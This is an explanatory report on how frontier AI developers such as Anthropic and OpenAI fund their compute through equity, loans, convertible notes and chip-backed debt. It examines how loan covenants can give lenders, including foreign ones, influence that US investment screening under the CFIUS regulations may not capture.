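# Foreign loans, convertible notes and control of frontier AI developers: what investment screening misses

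## How AI developers raise money and what governments screen

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments for national security risks. Reviewers can block a deal or impose conditions on it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, screens investments in the US. Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and most members of the European Union have their own systems. Officials mainly ask how much of a company the foreign investor will own, and how many votes and board seats it will get.

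Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Screening laws handle their share sales fairly well. But these developers and the companies around them also borrow on a scale few industries have matched, and lenders acquire rights too. Because those rights come from contracts rather than shares, they are harder for a screening authority to find and measure.

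### The basic kinds of financing

Equity is an ownership share in a company. The company never has to repay the buyer's money, and if it fails, shareholders collect only what remains after lenders and suppliers are paid. In return, shareholders usually get votes, most importantly for the directors, who appoint the management. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion this way in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Voting power at Anthropic does not match ownership, though. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A stock with one vote a share, and Class N stock, held mostly by strategic business partners, with the same economic rights but no vote. The seven founders hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1%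 of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits.

A loan is money that the borrower must repay with interest on agreed dates. Lenders' claims rank ahead of shareholders' claims. A lender with a security interest, the right to take named assets if the borrower defaults, also ranks ahead of other lenders for those assets. Lenders have no vote and rely instead on the loan contract and its covenants, which are the borrower's promises to do or not do certain things while the debt is outstanding.

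A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a ceiling. The company draws on the money when it needs to and usually pays a small fee on the undrawn part. The money it draws is ordinary debt, which ranks ahead of shareholders' claims and carries no vote. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September 2026, including available bank credit lines, according to a Fortune article summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, which leaves perhaps $14 or $15 billion in credit lines. A company can normally draw on a line only if it still meets the bank's conditions on the day it asks, so those conditions can matter before the bank has lent anything.

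Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) defines convertible notes as loans that investors can swap for shares. Until the swap, the holder is a lender with no vote but a right to be repaid before shareholders. Converting gives up that priority in exchange for shares and whatever votes they carry. Because holders can convert, they gain when the company's value rises. Accounting rules make Anthropic record the rising value of its notes and similar instruments as a loss, and this non-cash charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that it reached $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The charge is a rough gauge of how much future ownership can build up in a loan.

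Asset-backed debt is secured by particular assets, here mostly chips. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion of this financing for Anthropic's computing (Khaleej Times, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, 2026). A special purpose vehicle, meaning a separate company that exists only for the deal, borrows the money, buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic. In such structures the rent normally services the debt. First-lien lenders are repaid before second-lien lenders, and two unnamed sources put the first-lien part at about $43.5 billion. If Anthropic stops meeting its lease obligations, Broadcom makes up the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to the Fortune article. With $10 billion outstanding and a sale at $5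 billion, Broadcom would owe $2.25 billion. The loan gives the lenders no vote at Anthropic, and their borrower is the vehicle that owns the equipment rather than Anthropic itself.

### Why the developers need outside money

AI developers' largest expense is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 and the rest extends to 2045.

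A week earlier, when the headline total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it, just under a quarter, depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, Infobae reports. For other parts of the total, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it does not use, and can cancel only over a serious breach by the supplier. The total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint.

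Anthropic's revenue cannot yet pay for the computing capacity it has ordered, although the company is in better shape than its losses suggest. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least two thirds of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. That is slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months, which doesn't include salaries or other expenses.

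Timing makes the gap worse because a developer must book much of its capacity years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Someone has to cover the cost in the meantime. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, and that continued exponential growth would let it pay its commitments easily. This counts against the view that Anthropic is dependent on its financiers. Still, its September cash and all the proceeds of the November share sale add up to about $213 billion, under half of what falls due by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from future revenue or more outside money.

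OpenAI's finances are harder to establish because it has not published a prospectus. The Financial Times saw a company presentation that forecasts $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, against $856 billion for compute and infrastructure and $262 billion for everything else. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. On the same forecast, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. The forecast also assumes that revenue will rise almost tenfold in four years, from $36 billion to $350 billion, and the shortfall will be larger if revenue rises more slowly and spending does not fall to match. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars).

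Much of the borrowing happens one step away from the developer. In November 2025 the Financial Times added up the debt that OpenAI's partners had taken on, or were about to take on, to invest in the company or to build for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt* gives the parts:

- SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion.
- Blue Owl Capital and computing providers such as Crusoe depended on OpenAI deals to service roughly $28 billion of loans.
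- Banks were discussing another $38 billion for Oracle and the data-centre company Vantage, according to unnamed sources.

People close to OpenAI told the newspaper that the company itself had little debt at the time and had not used its $4 billion credit line. These figures are a year old, and OpenAI's partners have kept raising money since. In November 2026, Oracle announced about $10 billion of new debt and $10 billion of new stock, and it now calls its OpenAI contract fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

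Other companies took on this debt because lenders offered materially better terms when a more creditworthy tenant such as Oracle signed the lease, according to unnamed sources of The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. An official who examined only OpenAI's own shareholders and lenders in late 2025 would therefore have missed nearly all of it. Finding it would have required examining the other companies' lenders too, though none of this shows that those lenders are foreign, hostile or influential.

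### What screening is meant to prevent

Governments screen foreign investment because they fear what a foreign owner might do with a company. Data centres already attract such scrutiny. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which expects that CFIUS may examine foreign investments in American data-centre projects, particularly those with advanced computing technology or large stores of sensitive data. Foreign ownership of a frontier AI developer raises fears of three separate harms.

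**Access** means that the foreign party obtains something secret. The most valuable secret is the model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Training methods, research plans and customer data are also valuable. An owner might obtain any of these through a board seat, a right to inspect technical information, or staff placed inside the company. Outsiders can also gain access as customers, which even a perfect investment screening law would not prevent. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, and Barron's says these likely include other AI labs training their own models on Claude's answers.

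**Direction** means that the foreign party changes what the company does. It might push the developer to drop a line of research, release a model early, open an office in a particular country or sell to a particular customer. The foreign party can do this without learning any secrets, but it needs influence over the company's decisions, and voting shares are the familiar source. A foreign buyer of Anthropic stock on Nasdaq would acquire a claim on profits but little influence, because the founders' single share outvotes all the others together on ordinary matters and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board.

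**Denial** means that the foreign party cuts off supply, either of finished models to the people who depend on them or of chips, power or data-centre space to the developer. Users lost access to finished models in June 2026, after the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how companies and public bodies in allied states lost the models without notice and had no claim under their contracts, and it calls dependence on foreign-controlled models a serious security exposure. The episode shows the damage denial can do, but the order came from a government and involved no owner or lender, so it is not evidence that an investor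 has ever caused such damage.

The distinction matters most for lenders, because a financier may be able to cause one of these harms and not the others. Asking whether a foreign lender "has influence" is therefore too coarse. A bank with a security interest in a data center's chips has no obvious way to read the model weights on them, but it might be able to take the chips if the borrower defaults. A holder of convertible notes may have a contractual right to information even if it can't seize any assets.

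### Why the laws start from shares

Most screening laws start with a shareholding threshold. The authority can review an investment that takes the investor past a set percentage of the shares or votes, such as 10% or 25%. Officials have good reasons to use this test. A company has issued a definite number of shares, so the percentage is easy to calculate, and an investor can tell in advance whether a purchase will need approval. Companies must also keep a register of their shareholders, although the name in it may belong to an intermediary. Shares usually carry votes, votes choose directors, and directors run the company, so the percentage gives some indication of the investor's power as well as its financial stake.

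The method has gaps even when applied to shareholdings. A partner could own a tenth of Anthropic in Class N stock and cast no votes on ordinary matters, while the founders' company casts 50.1% of them with one share that has no economic value. Those two holders would rank in opposite order under a test based on shares and one based on votes. Contracts can further separate ownership from decision-making. According to Tom's Hardware, SoftBank's side builds and owns a data-centre project in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controls the design, down to how the chips connect to one another.

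Share thresholds cannot measure a lender's influence, because a company's dependence on a lender cannot be expressed as a percentage the way ownership can. A $5 billion loan may give the lender little power over a borrower that can replace it within a week, but decisive power over one that cannot. That power depends less on the amount than on what the contract forbids, what counts as a default and who else would lend. The contract terms are usually private, do not appear in any shareholder register, and may have no effect for years until the borrower gets into difficulty. A screening authority that waits for a foreign party to cross a share threshold may therefore never learn of such a lender.

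## How a loan can give the lender a say

While a borrower keeps the promises in its loan agreement, the lender mostly collects interest and reads reports. If the borrower breaks a promise, the lender may be able to demand all of its money back at once. It can then offer to hold off in exchange for changes in how managers run the company.

### From signing to seizure

The lender and borrower negotiate the covenants before they sign. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, describe three kinds. Affirmative covenants require the borrower to do certain things, such as sending the lender its accounts on time. Negative covenants restrict what it may do, such as selling assets, paying dividends or changing the nature of the business. Financial covenants set limits on accounting measures, such as a maximum ratio of debt to cash flow. The borrower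 usually has to meet these limits every quarter in private loan agreements, but in bonds it usually has to meet them only when it takes a particular step, such as issuing more debt. A bank therefore gets more chances to step in than a bondholder.

Some lenders want a say in who runs the borrower from the start. *Debt Contracting on Management* discusses loan clauses that restrict changes of management even when the borrower is financially healthy. One explanation it considers is that lenders dislike the uncertainty a new chief executive brings.

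A lender can also get valuable information from the borrower's financial reports. A lender to an AI developer might learn how much cash the developer has and how much it plans to spend on computing, although ordinary financial reports would not contain model weights.

Missing a financial covenant counts as a default even if the borrower has made every payment on time. The borrower must notify the lender, which may then accelerate the loan (demand immediate repayment) and cancel any undrawn credit. Few companies could repay a large loan immediately, so the threat is powerful even though lenders rarely carry it out. *Private Credit Perspectives* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, describes financial covenants in private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders) as early warnings, intended mainly to start a conversation while the borrower can still fix its problems.

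That conversation is about a waiver, the lender's agreement to overlook the breach. Digital Generation Systems, an American company, breached a limit on its debt in September 2005 and got a waiver about six weeks later. In return, according to Nini and colleagues, the lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved the amount it could spend on equipment and other long-term assets, and tightened the limits on its dividends. The company was far from bankruptcy, and its cash flow was very strong the following year.

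If the talks fail, the lender can accelerate the loan and take whatever assets or shares the borrower pledged, unless a bankruptcy court stops it. Owners often hand over control before that happens. Debevoise's *What Do Storm Clouds Portend for Private Credit?* (2025) lists four American companies that passed from private-equity owners to their lenders, including Pluralsight and the market intelligence company International Data Group. The owner of Alacrity Solutions, an insurance claims company, handed control to the lenders in February 2025 without going to court. ION Analytics' *Private credit sidesteps LME fights as sponsors quietly cede control* reports that such deals are becoming more common because they cost less than bankruptcy. When a lender takes shares, a screening authority has a change of ownership to examine, but a waiver does not change the shareholder register.

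### Why borrowers agree to this

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, explained why it can make sense to give a lender control only when things go badly. They imagined a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur with a project but no money. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things, such as the work itself, so they will sometimes disagree. A contract can't list the right decision for every future situation, so it has to settle who decides.

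In a simplified example with invented numbers, a project costs $85 million and the investor receives all the cash it produces. The entrepreneur values keeping the project going at $50 million, and good and bad times are equally likely.

| | Cash if the project continues | Cash plus the entrepreneur's $50m | Cash if the project closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good times | $100m | $150m | $110m |
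| Bad times | $20m | $70m | $80m |

Taking both people's interests into account, the project should continue in good times and close in bad times.

If the entrepreneur always decides, the investor would have to pay her $50 million to close the project in bad times, which leaves him $30 million. He would receive $65 million on average, less than the project costs, so he won't invest. If the investor always decides, he averages $95 million and will invest, but he closes the project even in good times to gain an extra $10 million, and the entrepreneur has no money to pay him to keep it open. The best arrangement is for her to decide in good times and for him to decide in bad times. He then averages $90 million, so he will invest, and each of them makes the right choice.

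Ordinary debt divides control in roughly this way, because the borrower decides as long as it meets its obligations. Covenants move the handover to the lender earlier. A court can't easily judge whether times are "bad", so covenants rely on something measurable that tends to accompany bad times, such as low net worth. This doesn't prove that debt always allocates control well. Vauhkonen (2002) showed in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only under an additional condition.

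A foreign lender may also violate the model's assumption that the investor cares only about money. The argument for giving the investor control depends on that assumption. If a state backs the lender and wants the borrower's technology, or wants the borrower to fall behind, the model gives no reason to expect the lender to make a good decision.

### What happens after a breach

It is hard to measure what lenders do with their power, because companies that breach covenants are usually doing badly and might have cut spending anyway. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) dealt with this by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant's threshold. If a loan requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $950 million is in breach and one with $1.05 billion is not, though the two are otherwise much alike. A sharp difference in how they behave is probably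 due to the breach.

In a study of American companies whose loans, made between 1994 and 2005, set a minimum for net worth or for the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts, companies that breached the minimum cut their quarterly investment by about 1% of their capital, a 13% drop from its previous level. The cuts were larger at companies with a single lender (2.3% of capital) than at those that had borrowed from a large syndicate (0.3%), and larger at companies new to their lender (1.7%) than at those with a long-standing one (0.2%).

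Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that they sometimes "advise" managers to reduce investment after a breach. They also steer companies away from growth projects and towards more reliable short-term income. An AI developer spends most of its money on a growth project, so such advice could affect it more than it would a restaurant chain.

Lenders can also write a spending limit into the loan agreement. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2006 working paper, published in 2009), Nini, Smith and Sufi examined 3,720 credit agreements that listed American companies signed between 1996 and 2005. They found that 32% capped capital spending, meaning spending on long-term assets such as buildings and equipment. A covenant breach made a cap 14 percentage points more likely in the borrower's next agreement.

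The spending caps seem to work. Where lenders introduced a new cap, almost half of the companies had spent more than the new limit the year before. Afterwards, fewer than 10% exceeded it, and over 60% spent just below it.

The evidence on chief executives is more striking but harder to interpret. In their 2009 working paper, published in 2012, Nini and colleagues searched the financial reports of 8,945 American companies from 1997 to 2008 and found 4,412 new covenant breaches. In the year before a breach, about 1.5% of the companies forced out their chief executive each quarter. That rose to just over 3% in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4% in the next one. A gradual decline in business would not easily explain such a sudden increase, which also appeared among the healthier companies in breach. Still, a board embarrassed by a breach might dismiss its chief executive without any lender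 asking. The lenders' role is clearer in some cases, such as that of the doughnut company Krispy Kreme, which replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as part of its concessions after a breach.

Lenders may also influence the board. *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* reports that breaches of loan terms change who sits on the board, particularly at companies that keep their chief executive.

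For AI developers, the most interesting question is how a lender's influence affects research. *Bank Interventions and Firm Innovation* (Gu, Mao and Tian, 2017) used patents to measure this effect. It compared companies just on either side of a covenant limit, in a sample of 1,642 companies from 1996 to 2008. Companies in breach later filed fewer patents, and the drop came from patents outside their main business. The patents they did file received about as many citations as before, although Gu, Mao and Tian warn that this measure is noisy. Companies in breach also tended to lose inventors whose work lay outside the main business. A lender that followed this pattern at an AI developer might leave the main models alone and cut exploratory work, which could include some safety research.

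Chava, Nanda and Xiao (2017), however, found in *Lending to Innovative Firms* that research spending fell sharply after a breach, mainly at companies whose research was less productive, and that innovative output did not suffer. Gu and colleagues instead found fewer patents but no clear change in research spending. They attribute the disagreement over patents to their use of more control variables. The effect on innovation is therefore much less certain than the effect on capital spending.

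### Do these findings apply to AI developers?

The studies show that lenders can change what a solvent company does, but their numbers probably don't apply to frontier AI developers. Most of the companies they studied were far smaller. The average loan in Chava and Roberts' net worth sample was about $139 million, less than a four-hundredth of the $63 billion of chip financing that banks arranged for Anthropic's computing. Gu and colleagues say that their paper is not about companies that focus on innovation.

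AI developers rent much of their computing capacity, so a cap on capital spending might not cover most of what they spend on computing. To restrain a developer, a lender would need a limit on computing contracts or on total spending. AI developers can also lose money while they grow quickly, so a lender would probably ask for a minimum cash balance instead of a ratio based on profits.

The richest developers are also a long way from breaching such a minimum. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, a small sum next to its cash reserves. The mechanism matters more for developers with less cash and for the smaller companies that build and own data centres.

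Recent evidence on private credit is closer in subject but weaker in quality, since most of it comes from law firms and credit analysts. It mainly concerns software companies:

- CreditSights finds that private lenders give software companies less freedom than syndicated lenders do. On average, a borrower may take on extra debt of about 1.6 times its annual earnings (before interest, tax and similar charges), against 3.2 times in syndicated loans.
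- Reed Smith's *Restructuring in distress what borrowers need to know when credit terms tighten* says that lenders to struggling technology companies increasingly swap their debt for shares, because these companies have few physical assets to seize.
- Lenders have also become more flexible about payment. More than a third of private credit agreements with software companies at the end of 2025 let the borrower add interest to the loan instead of paying it in cash, three times the share of three years earlier, according to estimates that the reporter Matt Tracy cites.
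- KBRA's *Private credit deep dive on AI and software* expects most of these borrowers to cope with the disruption that AI causes.

None of this evidence shows how a foreign lender would treat a frontier AI developer. The older studies don't either, because they measure what lenders do on average, and most lenders want to be repaid. Those studies show that the tools work, but not how a lender with political aims would use them.

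### A worked example: the cash floor

Suppose an AI developer has borrowed $3 billion from several lenders. It holds $4 billion in cash, including the loan, and spends $400 million a month more than it earns. A covenant in the loan requires it to keep at least $2 billion in cash. After five months it has exactly $2 billion and still complies, but in the sixth month its cash falls to $1.6 billion and it breaches the covenant. It has missed no payments and could operate for another four months, but it can't repay the $3 billion.

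The voting rules now determine what each lender can do. In a syndicated loan, lenders who hold more than half of the debt can usually decide whether to waive a breach or demand repayment. Changes to the amount owed, the interest rate or the repayment date typically need the consent of every lender they affect. If one foreign lender holds 60% of this loan and another holds 5%, the first can usually decide alone whether to waive a breach or demand repayment, but the second can typically still block changes to the amount, rate or date that affect it.

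| | Lender with 60% | Lender with 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets the developer's financial reports | Yes | Yes |
| Can waive the breach alone | Yes | No |
| Can block a waiver alone | Yes | No |
| Can demand repayment of the whole loan alone | Yes | No |
| Can refuse to be repaid later | Yes, for its own share | Yes, for its own share |

The lender with 60% can decide what to demand in return for a waiver. It might ask for monthly reports, more collateral, a turnaround specialist or a spending limit. If it insisted that the remaining $1.6 billion last a year, the developer would have to cut its monthly cash loss from $400 million to about $133 million, which might mean canceling a training run.

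The lender could also lower the floor to $1 billion, but the developer would breach the new floor in the eighth month and need another waiver. A lender that wanted lasting influence might prefer several short waivers to one long one.

The developer can refuse these demands if it finds money elsewhere. It would have needed about $2.8 billion of new money to stay above the original floor for a full year. Holding 60% of the debt does not entitle the lender to model weights or a board seat. The developer would have to agree to those, though it might be desperate enough to do so.

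The lender with 5% sees the same financial reports as the other lender but has little power over the developer's decisions, because the other lender can decide on its own anything that needs only a majority. The smaller lender's vote would matter only if nobody held a majority. If the other lenders split 48% to 47%, its 5% would decide the outcome.

The voting threshold also matters. If a waiver needed the approval of lenders holding two thirds of the debt, the lender with 60% could no longer grant one alone but could still block one. Any lender with more than a third could also block a waiver, and an official who looked only for majority lenders would miss a lender of that size.

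### A worked example: the convertible note

A convertible note can give its holder a stake whose size is unknown when the parties sign. Suppose a foreign investor buys a $2 billion note that converts into shares when the developer next raises money, at a 20% discount to the price new investors pay. The holder pays 80 cents for each dollar of shares, so the note converts into $2.5 billion of shares ($2 billion ÷ 0.8), leaving interest aside.

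The holder's percentage depends on what the whole company is worth after the sale. That is the value investors put on it beforehand, called the pre-money value, plus the new money and the $2.5 billion of shares from the note:

| | Developer does well | Developer does badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-money value, before the note's shares | $40bn | $8bn |
| New money | $8bn | $1bn |
| Shares from the note | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
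| Total | $50.5bn | $11.5bn |
| Holder's stake | about 5% | about 22% |

The same contract therefore gives the holder a larger stake if the developer struggles than if it succeeds. If the developer raised $1 billion, the holder's stake would exceed 10% at any pre-money value below $21.5 billion, and 25% at any below $6.5 billion. A screening authority that applied a 10% threshold at signing would have to guess the developer's future value.

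Such guesses can go wrong quickly. Around the time Anthropic filed to go public, some current and prospective investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

The terms of a convertible note can reduce uncertainty about the holder's eventual stake by setting a minimum conversion price or a maximum stake, and they can provide for non-voting shares. Without such limits, the holder's potential stake grows when the company is in trouble, which is also when the company is most likely to breach its loan covenants. An investor with both a loan and a convertible note could therefore gain influence through both in the same bad year.

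### Limits on lenders' power

The most important limit on a lender's influence is that a borrower in good standing can refinance. Two dozen companies moved about $24 billion of loans from private lenders to the syndicated market in the first eight months of 2025, according to Chronograph's *How Direct Lending Competition Is Impacting Private Credit Deal Terms*. A developer with $100 billion in cash has little reason to accept a lender's views on its research. But refinancing helps least just after a company breaches a covenant, when it matters most, because new lenders are then wary of the company.

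Strong borrowers can also refuse strict covenants. Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms* describes a "covenant-lite" loan, one with few or no regular financial tests, for the purchase of the services company JTC. The lenders included GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, according to a person with direct knowledge of the deal. GIC lent without the usual means of early influence, so we can infer little about a lender's influence from its nationality alone.

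Breaches have also become much rarer. Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, found that the share of listed American companies reporting a breach fell by roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019. They think lenders now accept later warnings of real trouble in exchange for fewer false alarms, mostly because the mix of listed companies has changed. Most studies of what happens after a breach use data from before 2009, when breaches were more common.

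Lenders may also watch less closely when they have good collateral. "Springing" covenants apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the borrower draws heavily on its credit line. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* links the spread of these covenants to the value of the borrower's assets. A lender that could recover its money by selling those assets gains little from close supervision. The same might be true of a loan secured by valuable chips, but chips lose value quickly, and the lender may become more demanding as they do.

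Most lenders also don't want to run a technology company. They want their money back, and a healthy borrower is more likely to pay. Bloomberg Law's *Default Warnings Start to Pile Up in Private Credit Market* (2025) reports that private lenders gave companies extra time during the pandemic. A lender's intervention may even help the borrower. In the study by Nini and colleagues, companies' cash flow recovered after they breached a covenant, and their shares then earned about five percentage points a year more than shares of similar risk. This is good evidence against treating every covenant as a threat, but higher profits would not reassure a government worried about who influences a developer's research.

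American law discourages lenders from taking over a borrower's management. If a lender interferes directly, courts may hold it liable for the harm that follows or move its claim behind those of other creditors. Lenders therefore tend to offer advice rather than give orders, and let managers work out what would make a waiver more likely. This makes outsiders less likely to find out that the lender had any influence.

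## The United States rule on foreign loans

A foreign bank can lend an American AI developer billions of dollars without telling CFIUS if the loan is ordinary. The exemption is in the committee's regulations, at 31 CFR 800.306. Without it, many ordinary loans might count as foreign control, because CFIUS defines control very broadly.

CFIUS can review only "covered transactions". Most of these are either deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, or smaller investments that give a foreign person certain rights in a sensitive one. CFIUS can also review a later change in an investor's rights that would have either effect, and any arrangement designed to evade review.

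### Control

Section 800.208 defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company. The power can come from shares, board seats, a contract or any other means, and it counts even if the holder never uses it. There is no minimum shareholding. The important matters include:

- selling, leasing, mortgaging or pledging the company's main assets
- reorganising, merging or dissolving the company
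- closing, moving or substantially changing its production, operating or research facilities
- major spending, issuing shares or debt, paying dividends and approving the operating budget
- choosing new lines of business
- signing, ending or failing to carry out significant contracts
- the company's policies on handling technical, financial and other confidential information
- hiring and dismissing senior managers, and employees with access to sensitive technology
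- changing the company's founding documents on any of these points

Loan covenants often deal with the same matters, such as asset sales, dividends and capital spending.

Some commenters complained that this threshold for control was low enough to discourage foreign investment. The Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, kept the threshold because Congress had not told it to narrow the definition, according to its *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). The definition excludes a few standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the power to block a sale of all the company's assets.

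### Covered investments

A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, let CFIUS review some investments that fall short of control. These "covered investments" must be in a company that works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which the regulations call a TID US business (for technology, infrastructure and data). Under section 800.211, the investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of three things:

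- **Technical information.** The investor gets access to important technical information that is not public.
- **A place on the board.** The investor gets a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director.
- **Involvement in decisions.** The investor takes part, other than by voting its shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

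A right to technical information counts from the day the investor receives the right. The Treasury Department says that whether or when the investor uses it does not matter. Financial information about a company's performance does not count as technical information, so a lender does not trigger the rule by learning a developer's cash balance.

These categories cover two of the three harms that governments fear from foreign owners. Technical information and board seats can give an investor access to secrets, and involvement in decisions can let it direct the company. The third harm is that a financier could deny a developer chips or money, but the ability to do so does not trigger the rule.

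CFIUS exempts some investors with close ties to certain allies, initially Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, from review of covered investments. It can still review a deal that would give an exempt investor control.

### The lending rule and its four examples

Under section 800.306, a foreign loan to an American business is not by itself a covered transaction, even if the lender takes a security interest in the borrower's shares or other assets. The text on the legal website FindLaw contains an exception for loans that give the lender a share of profits, the right to appoint directors, or comparable rights typical of an equity investment but not of a loan. CFIUS may treat such a loan as a covered transaction from the start.

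For an ordinary loan, CFIUS accepts a filing only when an actual or imminent default, or some other condition, creates "a significant possibility" that the lender will gain control. The same applies if the lender may gain shares in a TID business along with one of the three rights above. The regulation gives four examples, all involving a foreign bank and an American company:

| Facts | Result |
| --- | --- |
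| The company borrows and promises not to sell or pledge its main assets. | Not a covered transaction |
| The same company defaults and seeks bankruptcy protection. It cannot repay the bank, which has the only secured claim on its main assets, and the debt exceeds their value. | CFIUS accepts a filing before the court transfers the assets. The transfer is a covered control transaction. |
| The loan lets the bank appoint most of the board and receive dividends, and gives it power over important matters. | The loan is a covered control transaction. |
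| The loan lets the bank appoint one of 15 directors and receive dividends. The company is a TID business, and the bank has no power to decide important matters. | The loan is a covered investment. |

The company's promise not to sell or pledge its main assets concerns a matter on the list that defines control. The loan still escapes review because lenders routinely ask for such promises. In practice, CFIUS asks whether a right is normal in a loan rather than how much power it gives the lender over this particular borrower.

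In the cash-floor example, the foreign lender with 60% of the debt can affect research as much as a large shareholder could if it demands deep spending cuts in return for a waiver. But spending limits are common in loans, so CFIUS might well find no covered transaction. If the lender instead demanded a board seat and a share of profits, the loan would look much more like equity.

Access to technical information is harder to classify. A covered investment normally requires the investor to acquire equity or something that can become equity. Suppose a loan let the lender inspect a developer's training methods but gave it no board seat, share of profits or right to convert the loan into equity. CFIUS could argue that the inspection right is "comparable" to those of an equity investor, but none of the four examples deals with this case.

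A lender that seizes assets does not necessarily take over a business either. In the bankruptcy example, the assets going to the bank make up an American business. A data centre with its staff, customers and contracts would probably also count as one, but a few thousand chips in a warehouse might not, even if the developer badly needed them.

### Loans from several banks

A syndicated loan can qualify for a further exemption. It applies when the borrower defaults and a foreign lender acquires votes or assets as a result. According to FindLaw, the acquisition is not a covered transaction if a syndicate of banks made the loan and the foreign lender meets either of these conditions:

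- It needs the consent of a majority of the American participants to act, and cannot start any action against the borrower on its own.
- It does not lead the syndicate, and the loan documents prevent it from gaining control or any of the three rights that define a covered investment.

The foreign lender with 60% of the developer's loan fails the consent condition because it can demand repayment alone. A foreign lender with 5% could also fail it if the loan requires only a majority of all lenders, because the 60% lender can supply that majority without any American votes. The smaller lender would then have to rely on the other condition, which requires a specific restriction in the loan documents.

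The word "banks" may also matter, because investment funds make many of today's private loans and, read literally, the exemption would not cover a syndicate of funds. The general rule that a loan alone is not a covered transaction would still apply to those funds, but they would not get the special treatment after a default.

### Notes that can become shares

The regulations have separate provisions for convertible notes. Section 800.207 defines a contingent equity interest as an instrument that is not yet equity but can convert into equity or gives its holder a right to acquire it. The difficulty for CFIUS is deciding whether to consider only the rights the holder has today or also those it would gain on conversion.

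eCFR's *Timing rule for a contingent equity interest*, from the US government's online code of regulations, lists three factors that CFIUS considers:

- **Imminence:** how soon the conversion, or the event that triggers it, will happen.
- **Control over conversion:** whether it depends on something the investor controls.
- **Certainty about the stake:** whether the parties can reasonably work out, when the investor buys the note, how large a stake and what rights it would get.

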